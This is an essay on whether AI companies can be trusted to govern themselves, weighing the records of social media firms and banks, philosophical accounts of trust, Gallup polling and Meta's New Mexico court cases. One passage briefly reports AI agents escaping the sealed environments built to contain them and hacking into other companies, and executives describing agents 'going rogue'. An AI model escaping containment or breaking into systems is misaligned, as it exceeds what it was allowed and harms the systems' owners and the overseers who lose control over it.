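# Whether to trust technology companies with powerful AI, given the record of social media and banking

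## The argument and the companies it concerns

Critics of the AI industry often argue that past mismanagement of social media and finance is a reason not to trust companies with powerful AI. Companies such as Meta and Google ran social media through the 2010s largely under their own rules, and banks took the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis under supervisors who left much of the judgement to the banks. The critics infer that the public should not let companies govern a more consequential technology by themselves. This argument from the record is directed against self-regulation, in which an industry or company writes, applies and enforces its own rules.

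The argument gained a specific target on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Most of the six were frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports Trump's promise that the companies would be "policing each other" and notes that the accord closely resembles one President Biden struck with many of the same firms in 2023. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, replied on television that social media companies had also offered to police themselves a decade earlier (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*, Formosa Deportiva). The TechCentral.ie column *When it comes to AI, it's a jungle out there* states the reasoning most plainly, arguing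 that trust builds on past experience and that past experience with these companies does not inspire it.

### How critics have put it

A week before the UK government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, the British think tank IPPR published *UK's global AI summit risks being viewed as missed opportunity by history* (2023), in which its economist Carsten Jung said that self-regulation had failed for both social media companies and finance, and would fail for AI. IPPR objected to letting powerful corporations "mark their own homework" and asked for a national body with the power to investigate how companies deploy AI.

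In March 2024, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier made a longer version of the argument, confined to social media, in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media*, on Schneier on Security. They named five features that social media and AI share: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. Advertising drives much of the rest. Early internet users would not pay for websites, so platforms sold their attention to advertisers and put engagement ahead of everything else. Advertising also gives platforms a motive for surveillance, since advertisers pay more to reach people the platform knows more about. Sanders and Schneier cite a Consumer Reports analysis in which more than 2,200 companies tracked each Facebook user's web activity on Facebook's behalf. Virality means that one post can reach millions within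 minutes, and outrage spreads easily because platforms gain by showing people whatever they will click on and share. Lock-in makes it hard to leave, since a user who quits Facebook leaves friends, photos and contacts behind. Monopolization follows from network effects, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join, pushing the market towards a few large firms.

They argued that none of these features is evil in itself, and that the harm came from companies that pursued them without limits. They expected AI companies to do the same, by slipping paid recommendations into chatbots' answers and by offering personal assistants that hold so much information about their users that no one would want to start again with a rival.

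Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, draws on his experience as co-founder of Twitter's machine learning ethics team. His main complaint is that outsiders can check technology companies only when the companies allow it. In the late 2010s the platforms began to let outside researchers see internal data, but American law did not require this, and they could stop whenever they liked. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, in 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics, and in 2024 Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle. Belli argues that AI developers are now in the same position, since they run their own safety tests and ask the public to believe the results. Even the two laws on AI testing that he considers most meaningful, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53,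 rely mainly on self-assessment, in which the company picks the method, defines the harmful behaviour and publishes its own safety framework. He also argues that privacy law should come before the business model is established, and that incentives shape what users experience.

The five features have carried over to AI unevenly. Belli notes that OpenAI already shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users, so the forecast about advertising has come true at one very large company, though an advertisement in a chatbot falls short of the hidden kickback that Sanders and Schneier feared. Surveillance may be worse with AI, because people tell a chatbot directly what a social network had to infer. Virality fits less well, because a conversation with a chatbot is private. AI mostly supplies cheap material for somebody else's network, as with the botnet of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts, apparently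 run with ChatGPT, that Sanders and Schneier give as their example. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* describes an industry known for cutthroat competition. Such competition is a different worry from monopolization, and perhaps a bigger one for safety, since a company in a race has a reason to skimp on testing.

These critics also disagree, implicitly, about who failed. Belli and Sanders and Schneier put much of the blame on what companies did with their freedom. The New Statesman compared Rishi Sunak's wait-and-see approach to AI as British prime minister with the failure to regulate social media in the 2010s and reckless banking in the 2000s, which puts a good part of the blame on governments. This difference affects what the record can prove. If Facebook's managers were unusually careless or dishonest, the lesson is about them and the companies they still run. But if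 almost any company would have behaved the same way without supervision, the lesson applies equally to a new company with a spotless history.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. These companies, or companies like them, managed earlier powerful systems badly.
2. The causes of that mismanagement are still present.
3. The stakes are higher with AI.
4. So the public should not trust these companies to govern AI themselves.

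The evidence on past mismanagement consists of court records, internal company research, regulators' findings and studies of harm. Avvenire's *Perché con i chatbot rischiamo di ripetere gli errori* (2026) reports that Meta lost a case in Los Angeles in March 2026 over a young woman's mental health, and in August settled another for $18 billion without admitting fault. "Managed badly" can mean that a company caused harm nobody foresaw, hid a harm it knew about, or failed to deliver a safeguard it had promised. Concealment and broken promises matter far more to an argument about trust than honest mistakes do, so what executives knew and what they told the public at the time are more relevant to the premise than the total amount of harm.

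Whether the causes persist depends on incentives and law, and social media and AI differ there in at least one important way. Section 230, a US statute, generally shields social media platforms from liability for what their users post. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* reports that legal experts largely agree that chatbots will not have similar protection, because the company's own system produces the words. If the experts are right, AI companies face a threat of lawsuits that the platforms escaped for most of their history, and someone who blames the social media record on legal immunity should expect better conduct this time. But that depends on how courts rule. A more direct test is whether AI companies have kept the safety promises they have made since 2023 and how fully they have reported their own failures.

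The claim about stakes takes two forms. Sanders and Schneier stress breadth, arguing that social media did its damage through communication, while AI will also affect how people plan their days, design products, write laws and diagnose diseases. Others stress severity. Sanger mentions that someone could use a model to help make biological weapons, and describes a summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the sealed environments built to contain them and hacked into other companies. The evidence for breadth is already fairly strong, but the evidence for catastrophic severity comes partly from forecasts and partly from incidents that have so far been much smaller than a catastrophe.

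Higher stakes can support the conclusion even for someone who thinks AI companies are more careful than Facebook was. Suppose outside oversight costs *C* and would prevent a disaster of size *L* that self-governing companies would fail to prevent with probability *p*. Oversight is worth having whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is a hundred times larger, the same *C* is justified at a probability a hundred times smaller. This calculation assumes that oversight works and that *C* stays the same as the stakes rise. Neither is certain. If AI brings large benefits, rules that delay it also delay those benefits, which makes *C* larger.

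The argument is incomplete, because a company's poor record does not show that somebody else would do better, and several of the same critics think that governments handled social media badly too. The argument also needs to compare the companies with the regulators, public bodies or international institutions that might take over some of their decisions. Few of the critics want to stop companies from building AI. Sanders and Schneier propose disclosure rules, civil penalties, stronger antitrust enforcement and AI tools that governments would build under public control. Belli points to European food law, which defines what "safe" means and has national authorities take samples to check, while the business remains legally responsible.

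Some of the companies' own leaders accept part of the conclusion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the most effective way to slow development until safeguards catch up would be to regulate all frontier AI companies in the United States, with transparency rules and outside audits, as Nautilus reports. He then signed the voluntary accord. Ben Buchanan, one of the authors of the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known at the time that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough. (Buchanan has consulted for Anthropic and other firms.)

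### Which companies have a social media record

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. That limit moves as models improve, so lawmakers tend to define frontier models by the amount of computing used in training. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The developer knows things about the model that outsiders do not, because it holds the model itself, the data and methods used to build it, the results of internal tests, and unreleased versions that are earlier or stronger. It also sees how people use the product. Researchers can partly study a social media algorithm from outside by collecting what it shows on public profiles, but only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation, as Belli points out. An outside auditor may have to ask users to donate their chats.

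The companies may know more than outsiders and still not know enough. According to Sanger, they discovered almost all of the recent cases of misbehaving agents after the fact. In the interview that Formosa Deportiva carried, Khan pointed out that chief executives describe agents "going rogue", while press reports suggest that the companies had warning that their systems could act this way. People outside the companies have no good way to tell which account is true.

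Of seven prominent developers of general-purpose AI, five also run a social platform.

| Company | Main AI assistant | Social platform | Signed the September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Meta AI | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Yes |
| Google | Gemini | YouTube | Yes |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Grok | X, formerly Twitter | Yes, as SpaceX AI |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Douyin in China and TikTok abroad, with a minority stake in TikTok's US business | No |
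| Microsoft | Copilot, built partly on OpenAI's models | LinkedIn | No, though its representatives attended |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | None of comparable size; its Sora video app of 2025 had a shared feed | Yes |
| Anthropic | Claude | None | Yes |

The most direct form of the argument, that the same companies are doing it again, is therefore true of some companies but not others. *When Move Fast and Break Things Breaks People*, an article by the campaign group Digital Citizens Alliance, names Meta and Google as companies that went from social media to the front of the AI race. Meta is the clearest case, and has had the same chief executive throughout. Google belongs on the list because of YouTube, which was a defendant alongside Facebook in a recent case that ended in a multi-million-dollar judgment (Szalavitz, 2026, *Having struggled with addiction, I'm staying away from AI chatbots*). X is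 a mixed case. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, so other managers were responsible for its conduct in the 2010s, but the company decided under him to charge researchers for data. Microsoft runs a large network, LinkedIn, but it is hardly what the critics have in mind.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important companies in the field, have no comparable history in social media. The argument covers them only through the words "or companies like them", so the likeness has to be shown. Sanders and Schneier try to show it for OpenAI. It began as a nonprofit with a social mission. When its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in late 2023, Microsoft played a central part in restoring him, and in January 2024 OpenAI opened a store that took a share of customers' sales. Sanders and Schneier saw this as the start of the cycle that social media had gone through, in which a company first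 serves its users and later exploits them. Their case is reasonable, and the later arrival of advertising strengthens it, but it applies less easily to Anthropic. It also concerns how a company makes money from consumers, which is a rather different question from whether it can keep an autonomous agent inside a test environment.

Public distrust only loosely follows these distinctions. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust the industry, or even the safety advocates who come from inside it.

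### What the banking comparison can add

The argument compares the technology industry to banking, and that comparison is only as good as the resemblance between the two. None of the seven companies is a bank, and none packaged the mortgages behind the 2008 crisis. Most banking failures had nothing to do with technology companies, so they are not evidence about Meta's honesty or Google's competence.

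One of the two ways critics use the comparison is to predict how AI companies will behave. Banks sold complicated products that outsiders struggled to assess, risked losing business to rivals if they were cautious, and had a fair chance that somebody else would pay for a disaster. If AI companies share those conditions, the banks' behaviour is some guide to theirs. In *If the AI bubble does burst, taxpayers could end up with the bill*, Bhardwaj argues that the AI sector may have become too big to fail and that taxpayers could have to rescue it as they rescued the banks, which officially cost the UK £23 billion. He is warning of a financial collapse, however, and a company can build safe or dangerous models whatever its financial health. His warning is therefore relevant to the companies' incentives but provides little evidence about the safety of what they build.

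Writers also use the banking record to choose remedies, since finance has tried many forms of supervision. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, concludes from that history that industry bodies can play a narrow role in governing AI but cannot replace public oversight. IPPR wanted national AI supervisors to cooperate across borders as financial regulators do.

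Banks before 2008 had licences, capital requirements and government supervisors, far more outside control than American developers of frontier AI had in 2026. Critics can argue that if banks failed under that much supervision, companies with less of it deserve even less trust. But the same history suggests that creating a regulator would not be enough to make AI companies trustworthy, because the banks already had several.

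## What it means to trust a company

People rely on a company when they act on the expectation that it will do something, whatever its motives. They trust it when they also count on its competence, honesty or goodwill in matters they cannot check. A company is trustworthy when its qualities make it deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Trust is warranted when the available evidence justifies it.

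Evidence can warrant trust in a company that does not deserve it. Before 2015, drivers had decent evidence for Volkswagen's emissions figures because the cars had passed official tests. But Volkswagen had installed software that detected the tests and cut emissions only while they ran. People can also trust a company without good reason and come to no harm. The argument from the record has to show only that the evidence does not justify trusting AI companies to govern themselves, not that they will betray anyone.

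### How philosophers separate trust from reliance

Annette Baier complained in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that moral philosophers had said very little about trust, and many later accounts start from hers. She illustrated reliance with a shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they can rely on new guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him careful. Trust, for Baier, means depending on another person's goodwill. As a first approximation, she defined it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Kant's neighbours are said to have told the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not let down, because they were relying on his habits rather than his goodwill.

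Baier also thought of trust as having three parts, in which one person trusts another with a particular thing and leaves the other some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well, because nobody entrusted him with the decor. "Do you trust OpenAI?" is therefore too vague a question. Someone might sensibly trust the company to keep ChatGPT running but not to decide when a new model is safe enough to release, which is the kind of discretion that self-regulation gives it.

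The political theorist Russell Hardin's account of trust does not require goodwill, which is a lot to expect of a corporation. As Dwork and Minow (2022) present it in *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, I trust you when I think your interests include mine to some extent, usually because you want our relationship to continue. A company that treats its customers well in order to keep them would qualify. Dwork, a computer scientist, and Minow, a legal scholar, use Hardin's account to explain distrust of social media platforms, whose interests diverge systematically from their users'. Hardin's mechanism also seems to depend on customers being able to notice bad treatment and leave, and lock-in makes leaving harder. The people a frontier model might harm most, such as the owners of a computer system that an AI agent breaks into, may not be customers, in which case the company has no relationship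 with them to preserve.

In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley set motives aside and proposed that trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work. You might come to rely on the leftovers, but if she eats everything one day, she has broken no commitment and you have no grounds to feel betrayed.

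Hawley's account is the easiest to apply to AI companies, because outsiders can read a published safety framework or a signed accord but can't observe an executive's motives. People can still disagree about what counts as a commitment, since Hawley thought a role or an established practice could create one without any promise. When Twitter ended free data access for researchers, it may have broken no explicit promise, but it would still have broken a commitment in Hawley's sense if years of open access had created one.

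The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and later talks that people should place trust well, by judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and that institutions should give them evidence they can use to judge this. She objected to the common idea that society needs more trust, because more trust in untrustworthy people would be bad. A company's campaign to raise public trust in AI helps people place trust well only if it contains such evidence.

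Philosophers disagree about how much evidence trust requires. Baier thought that reasonable trust needs good grounds for confidence in the other person's goodwill, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will. The weaker condition suits asking a stranger for directions. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley reports Deborah Tollefsen's view that people have no default reason to accept what an organisation says without evidence that it is reliable. If she is right, OpenAI and Anthropic gain little from having no social media record, because the absence of evidence against them is not evidence that they are reliable. Tollefsen's rule seems the better one here, because a company that reports on the safety of its own product has money at stake in the answer, while a stranger gains nothing by sending you the wrong way.

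### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Management researchers have mostly worked from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) still uses that definition for public trust in AI. The 1995 paper also names three grounds on which people judge a party trustworthy. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles that this person finds acceptable, including keeping one's word.

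A company can fail on one ground and do well on the others. An AI company that leaks users' conversations because an engineer configured a server badly has failed in ability, but it may care a great deal about its users. Another company may keep a feature that it knows is bad for teenagers because the feature sells advertising. That company has put profit ahead of its users, though its engineers may be superb and it may never have lied about the feature. A third company that claims to have run a safety test when it has not is deceiving the public, even if its model is safe.

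The three grounds also limit what the social media record can prove about AI. Poor content moderation in a language that few of a platform's staff could read is some evidence about the company's ability to moderate content, but very little about whether it can secure the files that contain an AI model. A decision to keep a harmful feature for revenue is better evidence about a later product, if that product earns money in a similar way.

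The three grounds are not fully independent, because judgments of a company's ability and benevolence depend on its integrity. Outsiders learn about a frontier AI company's ability and benevolence largely from what it reports about itself, and if it has lied, they have to discount those reports too. A failure of ability does not undermine trust in a company's integrity as easily, though hiding one is itself a failure of integrity. A company that admits to a leak has shown poor engineering, but it has also given people some reason to believe its next announcement.

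### Three cases

A depositor with an insured account has little reason to think about whether her bank is well run, because the insurer repays her if it fails. She relies on the insurer to protect her savings and on the bank for little more than a working card, so her lack of worry is very little evidence that the bank deserves trust. The public has no comparable protection against a disaster that a frontier model helps cause, and money would not repair the worst harms people fear.

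An honest but incompetent company is a harder case, because many people look for honesty first. *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (Hawley, 2015) describes people who are untrustworthy without being dishonest. One is nice and cannot refuse a request, so she takes on too much and misses her deadlines. Another sincerely overestimates his own skills. An AI company could resemble either. It might promise to keep its agents inside a test environment, believe it can, and be wrong. Hawley's definition covers this failure better than Baier's first definition, which emphasizes ill will. Someone who relies on a commitment needs the other party to be able to meet it as well as willing.

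Hawley also noticed an opposite vice, which is to avoid letting anyone down by promising only to try. AI companies face the same temptation when they write their safety frameworks, since a company that commits only to "aim" for adequate safeguards can hardly break its commitment. Counting kept and broken promises would therefore make a company that promised very little look better than it should.

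A company that behaves well only while someone is watching is like Baier's shop with the guards in place. Volkswagen is a real example, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Philosophers broadly agree that such a company is not trustworthy. Hawley remarked that someone who reliably follows a despot's orders under duress is not displaying trustworthiness, even if the despot is benevolent. It may still be reasonable to rely on the company as long as the watching continues and covers what matters. But good behavior under observation is weak evidence of how the company behaves unobserved, at least when it can tell whether it is being watched.

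### Whether anyone can trust a company at all

Hawley came to doubt that the difference between trust and reliance matters for organisations. With individuals, she argued in 2017, the distinction explains why we resent a friend who breaks a promise but not a tent that leaks. It also identifies the respects in which a person owes us reliability, since nobody owes it in every respect. But she thought we can manage without the distinction for groups. She compared a company's public statement to a reading from a complicated machine. We can hold the people who designed, operate and maintain the machine responsible for the reading without supposing that the machine asserted anything. We don't need to know who they are, just as we can resent whoever wrote graffiti on the front door without knowing their name. And where an organisation's reliability matters to us, we can simply require it.

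That last step is the weakest for present purposes. Hawley called her answer tentative and qualified the step by saying that we can at least require reliability of public institutions, but the frontier AI companies are private. Critics and defenders of self-regulation disagree about whether the public should require reliability of those companies.

In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) replies with the case of a factory that may be polluting a town's water. A worried resident can test the waste water, read the evidence the company sent to the environmental regulator, or take the company at its word. Unlike testing the water, taking the company's word requires trust in the company, because it chose the words and could have chosen them to mislead. Hawley's picture of a machine reading leaves out the possibility of deliberate deception. In AI, the equivalent choice is between examining a model,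 reading the developer's safety report, and believing the press release.

Bennett thinks an organisation can be a proper object of trust if it can make commitments, act on them, and respond to reasons that other people give it. Companies seem to do all three. They sign contracts, know what the law requires of them, and sometimes change course when given a good argument. Trusting a company is also not always the same as trusting its staff. Someone can think well of everybody who works at a company and still expect its bureaucracy to thwart them. Bennett adds that people can rely on a company without trusting it. Someone who disapproves of drug companies' profit motive might still have counted on that motive to produce a Covid vaccine quickly.

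Bennett concedes to Hawley that resentment may not be the right response to a company, even one as negligent as BP in the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers. Pouryousefi and Tallant (2025) take this difficulty more seriously in *On the possibility of a normative account of corporate trust*, arguing that on the leading theories you can trust only something you could properly blame. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned when the company's scandal broke, but it is unclear whether he, the firm or both were to blame. Pouryousefi and Tallant conclude that nobody has yet adequately explained what it would mean to blame, and therefore to trust, the firm itself. On Clark's more optimistic view, set out in a doctoral thesis, an organisation takes on an obligation when it offers others its reliability as a reason to act. An AI company does roughly this when it publishes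 a safety framework and invites customers and governments to plan around it.

Both sides would judge an AI company on much the same evidence, namely what it promised to do and whether it did it. They disagree about what that evidence shows after the people running the company change. If only individuals can be untrustworthy, then Twitter's conduct before 2022 counts against managers who have since left, and the record means little for X today. If the company itself makes commitments, a new owner inherits them. Bennett's view fits legal practice better, since a contract or a consent order still binds a company after the executive who signed it has gone. But a new owner can also replace the staff and procedures that produced the old record, so Twitter's record is weaker evidence about X than Meta's is about Meta.

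### Whether oversight supports trust or replaces it

Many people who want to restore trust in companies see outside controls as part of the remedy. *Do corporations have a duty to be trustworthy?*, a British Academy paper, argues that measures from the state, professional bodies, unions or consumer groups may make a company's internal measures more reliable. The paper pairs regulation and the threat of punishment with efforts to change a company's values and culture. Dwork and Minow point to X-rays, which people distrusted until regulation, professional training and health standards won them wide acceptance. In this case, oversight justified trust by providing evidence that the public could not have gathered for itself.

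The opposing view is that lawmakers should stop trying to build trust and write rules that work without it. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, published a framework called "Zero Trust AI Governance". The name comes from computer security, where a "zero trust" network checks every request, even from inside the organisation. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, said that public distrust of AI companies was appropriate after a decade of crises and that the evidence showed self-regulation does not work. She was also suspicious of the companies' requests for regulation, observing that OpenAI asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which left out everything it was already selling. Under the framework, regulators would enforce existing laws more vigorously, lawmakers would set simple prohibitions, and companies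 would have to prove that their systems are not harmful.

A zero-trust policy has the advantage that nobody has to guess at a company's motives. It applies equally to Meta and Anthropic, despite their different histories. It also fits Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor it, then every effective check reduces the amount of trust people need.

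Checks probably could not remove the need for trust entirely. An inspector sees some of a company's work, some of the time, and often depends on the company to say where to look. The public must then rely on the inspector's skill and honesty. Dwork and Minow argue that reviews by outside monitors do not build trust unless people trust the monitors, and that disclosure can even feed misunderstanding when people are already distrustful. Computer security has the same limit, because an organisation that verifies every request still relies on the software that does the verifying.

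The two views conflict less when we consider who is doing the trusting. *Trust as an unquestioning attitude* (Nguyen, 2022) suggests that to trust something is to rely on it and stop deliberating about whether it is reliable. An inspector should never take that attitude towards the company she inspects, but patients reasonably take it towards X-ray machines all the time, because other people keep checking the machines for them. So zero trust is a good rule for regulators and auditors, and if they follow it well, ordinary people may have grounds for trust. But inspectors don't see all of a company's work. For the rest, the public still depends on the company's competence and honesty, so its record is relevant.

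### What surveys of trust measure

Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,001 American adults between June 1 and 15, 2026, and asked how much confidence they had in various institutions. It found that 20% had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 28% for banks.

| Institution | A great deal | Quite a lot | Some | Very little | Top two answers |
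|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 10% | 18% | 44% | 26% | 28% |
| Large technology companies | 9% | 11% | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Big business | 6% | 11% | 34% | 46% | 17% |
| Congress | 4% | 5% | 34% | 52% | 9% |

The figure for technology companies was 26% in 2023, then a record low, according to The Washington Times (2023). The margin of error in the 2026 poll is four points for the full sample and five for questions that Gallup put to half of it, so a six-point fall is not much larger than chance could produce. Gallup also reports that Americans' average confidence in major institutions is close to the lowest it has recorded in more than four decades. Some of the low score for technology companies probably reflects this general loss of confidence rather than anything Google or Meta did.

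Measured trust depends heavily on how the question is asked. Another Gallup survey found that a median of 63% of people had confidence in their banks across the 25 countries that the 2008 crisis hit hardest, as ABA Banking Journal's *Survey* (2026) reports. The American figure was about 62%, according to EMARKETER's *Trust in banking is an uphill battle, per Gallup*. That is more than double the 28% in the table, for the same country in the same year, probably because the international survey asks for a yes or a no, while the American poll offers four answers and its headline figure includes only the top two. Adding people with "some" confidence raises the American poll's figures to 72% for banks and 58% for large technology companies, so the same poll could be reported as showing that most Americans have at least some confidence in large technology companies.

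Neither survey separates AI developers from other companies. A respondent who hears "large technology companies" may think of a phone, a delivery service or a social network, so their answer is weak evidence of whether they would trust Anthropic to decide when a model is safe. "Confidence" also combines the three grounds, so someone who thinks Google is brilliant but unscrupulous can't report both judgments.

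Even a perfect survey would measure trust rather than trustworthiness, because the respondents have not inspected the companies. Politics also affects their answers. In 2024, Gallup found Democrats more confident than Republicans in large technology companies, and in 2026 it found the opposite. A change in the companies' competence or honesty is unlikely to explain that reversal. Lai and colleagues' mathematical model of public trust in AI has the same limit, since its trust scores represent what people perceive rather than actual fairness or harm. In the model, trust in a system can be high and still move further and further from that level after a single controversy. Banks show that high public trust can be misplaced. 76% of Americans told Gallup that they trusted American banks while the banks were taking the risks that led to the crash.

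## What the social media companies did, and what is disputed

Critics accuse the social media companies of deceiving the public, harming their users and neglecting warnings. These charges require different kinds of evidence. A jury can decide whether a statement was misleading by comparing it with what executives knew. Deciding whether Instagram made teenagers depressed requires an estimate of how they would have felt without it. Most of the best evidence concerns Meta, called Facebook until 2021, because lawsuits and a whistleblower made many of its internal documents public. Rivals whose documents remain private may look better than they should.

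### Deception: Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz on Facebook. At the time, an app could often collect data about the friends of anyone who used it. A lawyer for New Mexico told jurors in an opening argument, reported by States Newsroom, that 270,000 people took the quiz but it exposed the data of more than 87 million, including nearly 350,000 in New Mexico. Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that worked for Ted Cruz and later for Donald Trump.

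Facebook knew of the misuse by December 2015, when *The Guardian* reported that the Cruz campaign was using the data. Facebook removed the quiz and asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not tell the affected users. For more than two years afterwards, it told investors in its filings that someone might misuse its users' data, although it knew that someone already had. The scale of the operation became public in March 2018, after Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, spoke to journalists. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission case over its filings to investors, without admitting or denying the allegations. It also paid the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over its privacy practices, which outside assessors had been reviewing under an earlier settlement.

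Kogan broke Facebook's rules when he passed the data on, and a dishonest developer can deceive any company. Facebook has less excuse for what it told people after it found out.

New Mexico sued Meta in 2021. In 2022, Meta agreed to pay $725 million to settle a class action by users, and it then told New Mexico that this settlement would also end the state's lawsuit (Rosenblatt, 2023, *Meta says its $725 million lawsuit settlement ends Cambridge Analytica scandal*). The state objected, and a Santa Fe jury heard the case in September 2026.

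On September 25 the jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders about privacy and content moderation were misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. But they found no proof of the state's allegation that Meta had made false claims about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19, according to International Business Times Australia's *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico*.

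Associated Press' *Meta Ordered to Pay New Mexico $25 Billion for Deceiving Users* (2026) quotes a 2010 newspaper article by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that was part of the state's evidence. He wrote that users had control over how Facebook shared their information and that the company would never sell it. Meta still says that it does not sell user data, which may well be true. But an app could take the data of a person whose friend had opened it, so users could lack control over their data even if Facebook never sold it. On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew concluded that the promise of control was false and that the deception was intentional.

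New Mexico law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each willful violation. The jury counted violations by multiplying the number of misleading statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them. For some statements it counted all 2.1 million residents, including those who did not use Facebook. The total came to more than 43 million violations, which at the maximum rate would have cost Meta $219.5 billion. Mathew reduced this to $25 billion, with interest at 15% a year until Meta pays, as Mint reports. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had proposed no more than $3.45 billion.

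Mathew also found that Facebook never carried out the comprehensive inquiry it had promised after the scandal into other apps that might have taken users' data. Senior executives pressed staff to keep costs down, the investigators had inadequate resources and methods, and the company was reluctant to create expectations for future investigations. Mint reports that he described the inquiry as deliberately ineffective. *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told* (Salvatore, 2026) reports that a former employee had given the jury a similar account, testifying that executives' anger over the cost had weakened the work. The inquiry did lead Facebook to suspend tens of thousands of apps by September 2019. Still, Mathew's finding may be the most useful one in the case for anyone deciding whether to let a company investigate its own accidents.

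Meta said it would appeal and was confident of winning. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". In court, Meta's lawyers argued that the state had not proved that the company's statements misled or harmed anyone in New Mexico. They also called the evidence outdated and pointed out that in five years the state had found only one other data breach, according to The Pulse of NH's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion*. That last point is weaker if Facebook's own search for other breaches was deliberately ineffective, because such a search would be likely to find few.

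Meta has a much stronger objection to how the violations were counted. CNA's *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* quotes Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, who thinks the penalty is most vulnerable on whether a statement can count as a violation without proof that a particular person saw it. Another law professor, Eric Goldman, suspected a lot of duplicate counting. New Mexico had about 1.4 million active Facebook users in 2020. If the jury had counted each of them once, the maximum penalty would have been $7 billion. A higher court could therefore cut the penalty heavily without overturning the finding that Facebook misled people, although Meta is expected to challenge that finding too. As of late October 2026, the appeal was still to come, and experts expected it to take a long time.

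### Harm: the New Mexico child-safety case

New Mexico's other lawsuit, filed in December 2023, concerned sexual exploitation and mental health. State investigators set up accounts for fictional children, with posts about a softball league and a lost baby tooth, and recorded how many adult strangers approached them (KUNM's *Podcast goes inside the New Mexico sting operation against Meta* (2026)). At least one account used an adult's age, because Facebook would have restricted the profile of a 13-year-old. That account showed what can happen to a child who lies about her age, as many do, but it did not test Facebook's protections for accounts that give a child's real age.

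In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks to young users. The judge had asked jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because they were not properly informed, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jury counted 75,000 and imposed the maximum fine of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. This count was far more restrictive than the later jury's because it included only people whose behavior the deception had changed. Under the same state law and maximum fine, one jury counted 75,000 violations and the other 43 million, so the size of a penalty is a poor guide to how badly a company behaved.

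Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled on August 6, without a jury, that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole public. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory to argue that a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. Biedscheid agreed in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), and treated the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

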